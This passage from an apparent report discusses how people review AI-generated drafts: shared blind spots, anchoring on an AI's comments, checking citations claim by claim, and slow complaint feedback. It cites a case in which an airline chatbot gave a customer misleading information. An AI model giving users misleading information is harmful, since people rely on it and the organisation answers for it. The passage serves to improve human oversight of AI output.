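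The estimate is too low when reviewers share a blind spot. One EduPanel video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted this explanation as essentially correct, but the AI caught the error. The extra reviews didn't help because none of the experts knew enough biology. Similarly, two programmers reviewing a shop's refund policy could agree completely and miss the same breach of consumer law. The shop would gain more from pairing one of them with someone from the complaints desk.

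Reviewers also stop being independent once they read the same AI's comments. The experts agreed with one another more after seeing the AI's scores and reasons (a standard measure of agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50). Their ratings also became more accurate, so some of the added agreement came from better judgment. But agreement between people who have read the same explanation is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers. The second reviewer should record her verdict before she sees either the first reviewer's or the agent's reasons.

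### One claim at a time

Breaking a draft into separate claims gives a reviewer small questions that she can answer. For each citation, she can check whether the source exists, whether it contains the passage, and whether the passage supports the point. Each check would have caught errors in Deloitte's report that an easier one would miss. Only the third check, which is the slowest, would have caught the problem with the Carney citation.

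In experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people relied less on wrong answers when the AI supplied sources. This gives some support for a rule that reviewers must check every claim, but the experiments tested the effect of making claims easier to check, not the effect of the rule itself. Sources also help only if someone opens them, which may not have happened with the 67 in South Africa's draft.

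Checking a list of claims can also miss what the draft omits and how its clauses combine. The refund policy might contain 30 true statements but not cover parcels left with a neighbour. Its clauses might each be reasonable but together require a customer to return a broken kettle within 14 days, in its original box, at her own expense. It would be sensible for the reviewer to read the policy once as a customer would before checking individual claims.

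### Following up on what happened

The shop could also wait a month, then check for misfiled emails by looking up every email that moved to another queue, along with a random sample of those that didn't. The sample matters because some misfiled emails never move. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance what counts as an incident and keep the records needed to investigate it.

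None of the studies here measures how much such audits improve a reviewer's work. The public cases show that outcomes can expose an error, but this depended on outsiders who cared enough to complain. In a similar Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a customer relied on misleading information from the airline's chatbot. A tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

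A flawed policy may draw too few complaints for the reviewer to notice the problem. Suppose an unfair clause affects one refund in 500 and one affected customer in ten complains. A shop with 1,000 refunds a month would expect one complaint about the clause every five months, and would have a 55% chance of receiving none in the first three months. By then the reviewer may have approved several more policies with the same clause.

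A reviewer learns little from late feedback if she can't remember why she approved the draft. When she approves it, she could write down which clause she is least sure of and what complaint would show that she was wrong. She can then compare any complaint with that note rather than with her memory, which the outcome may have changed.
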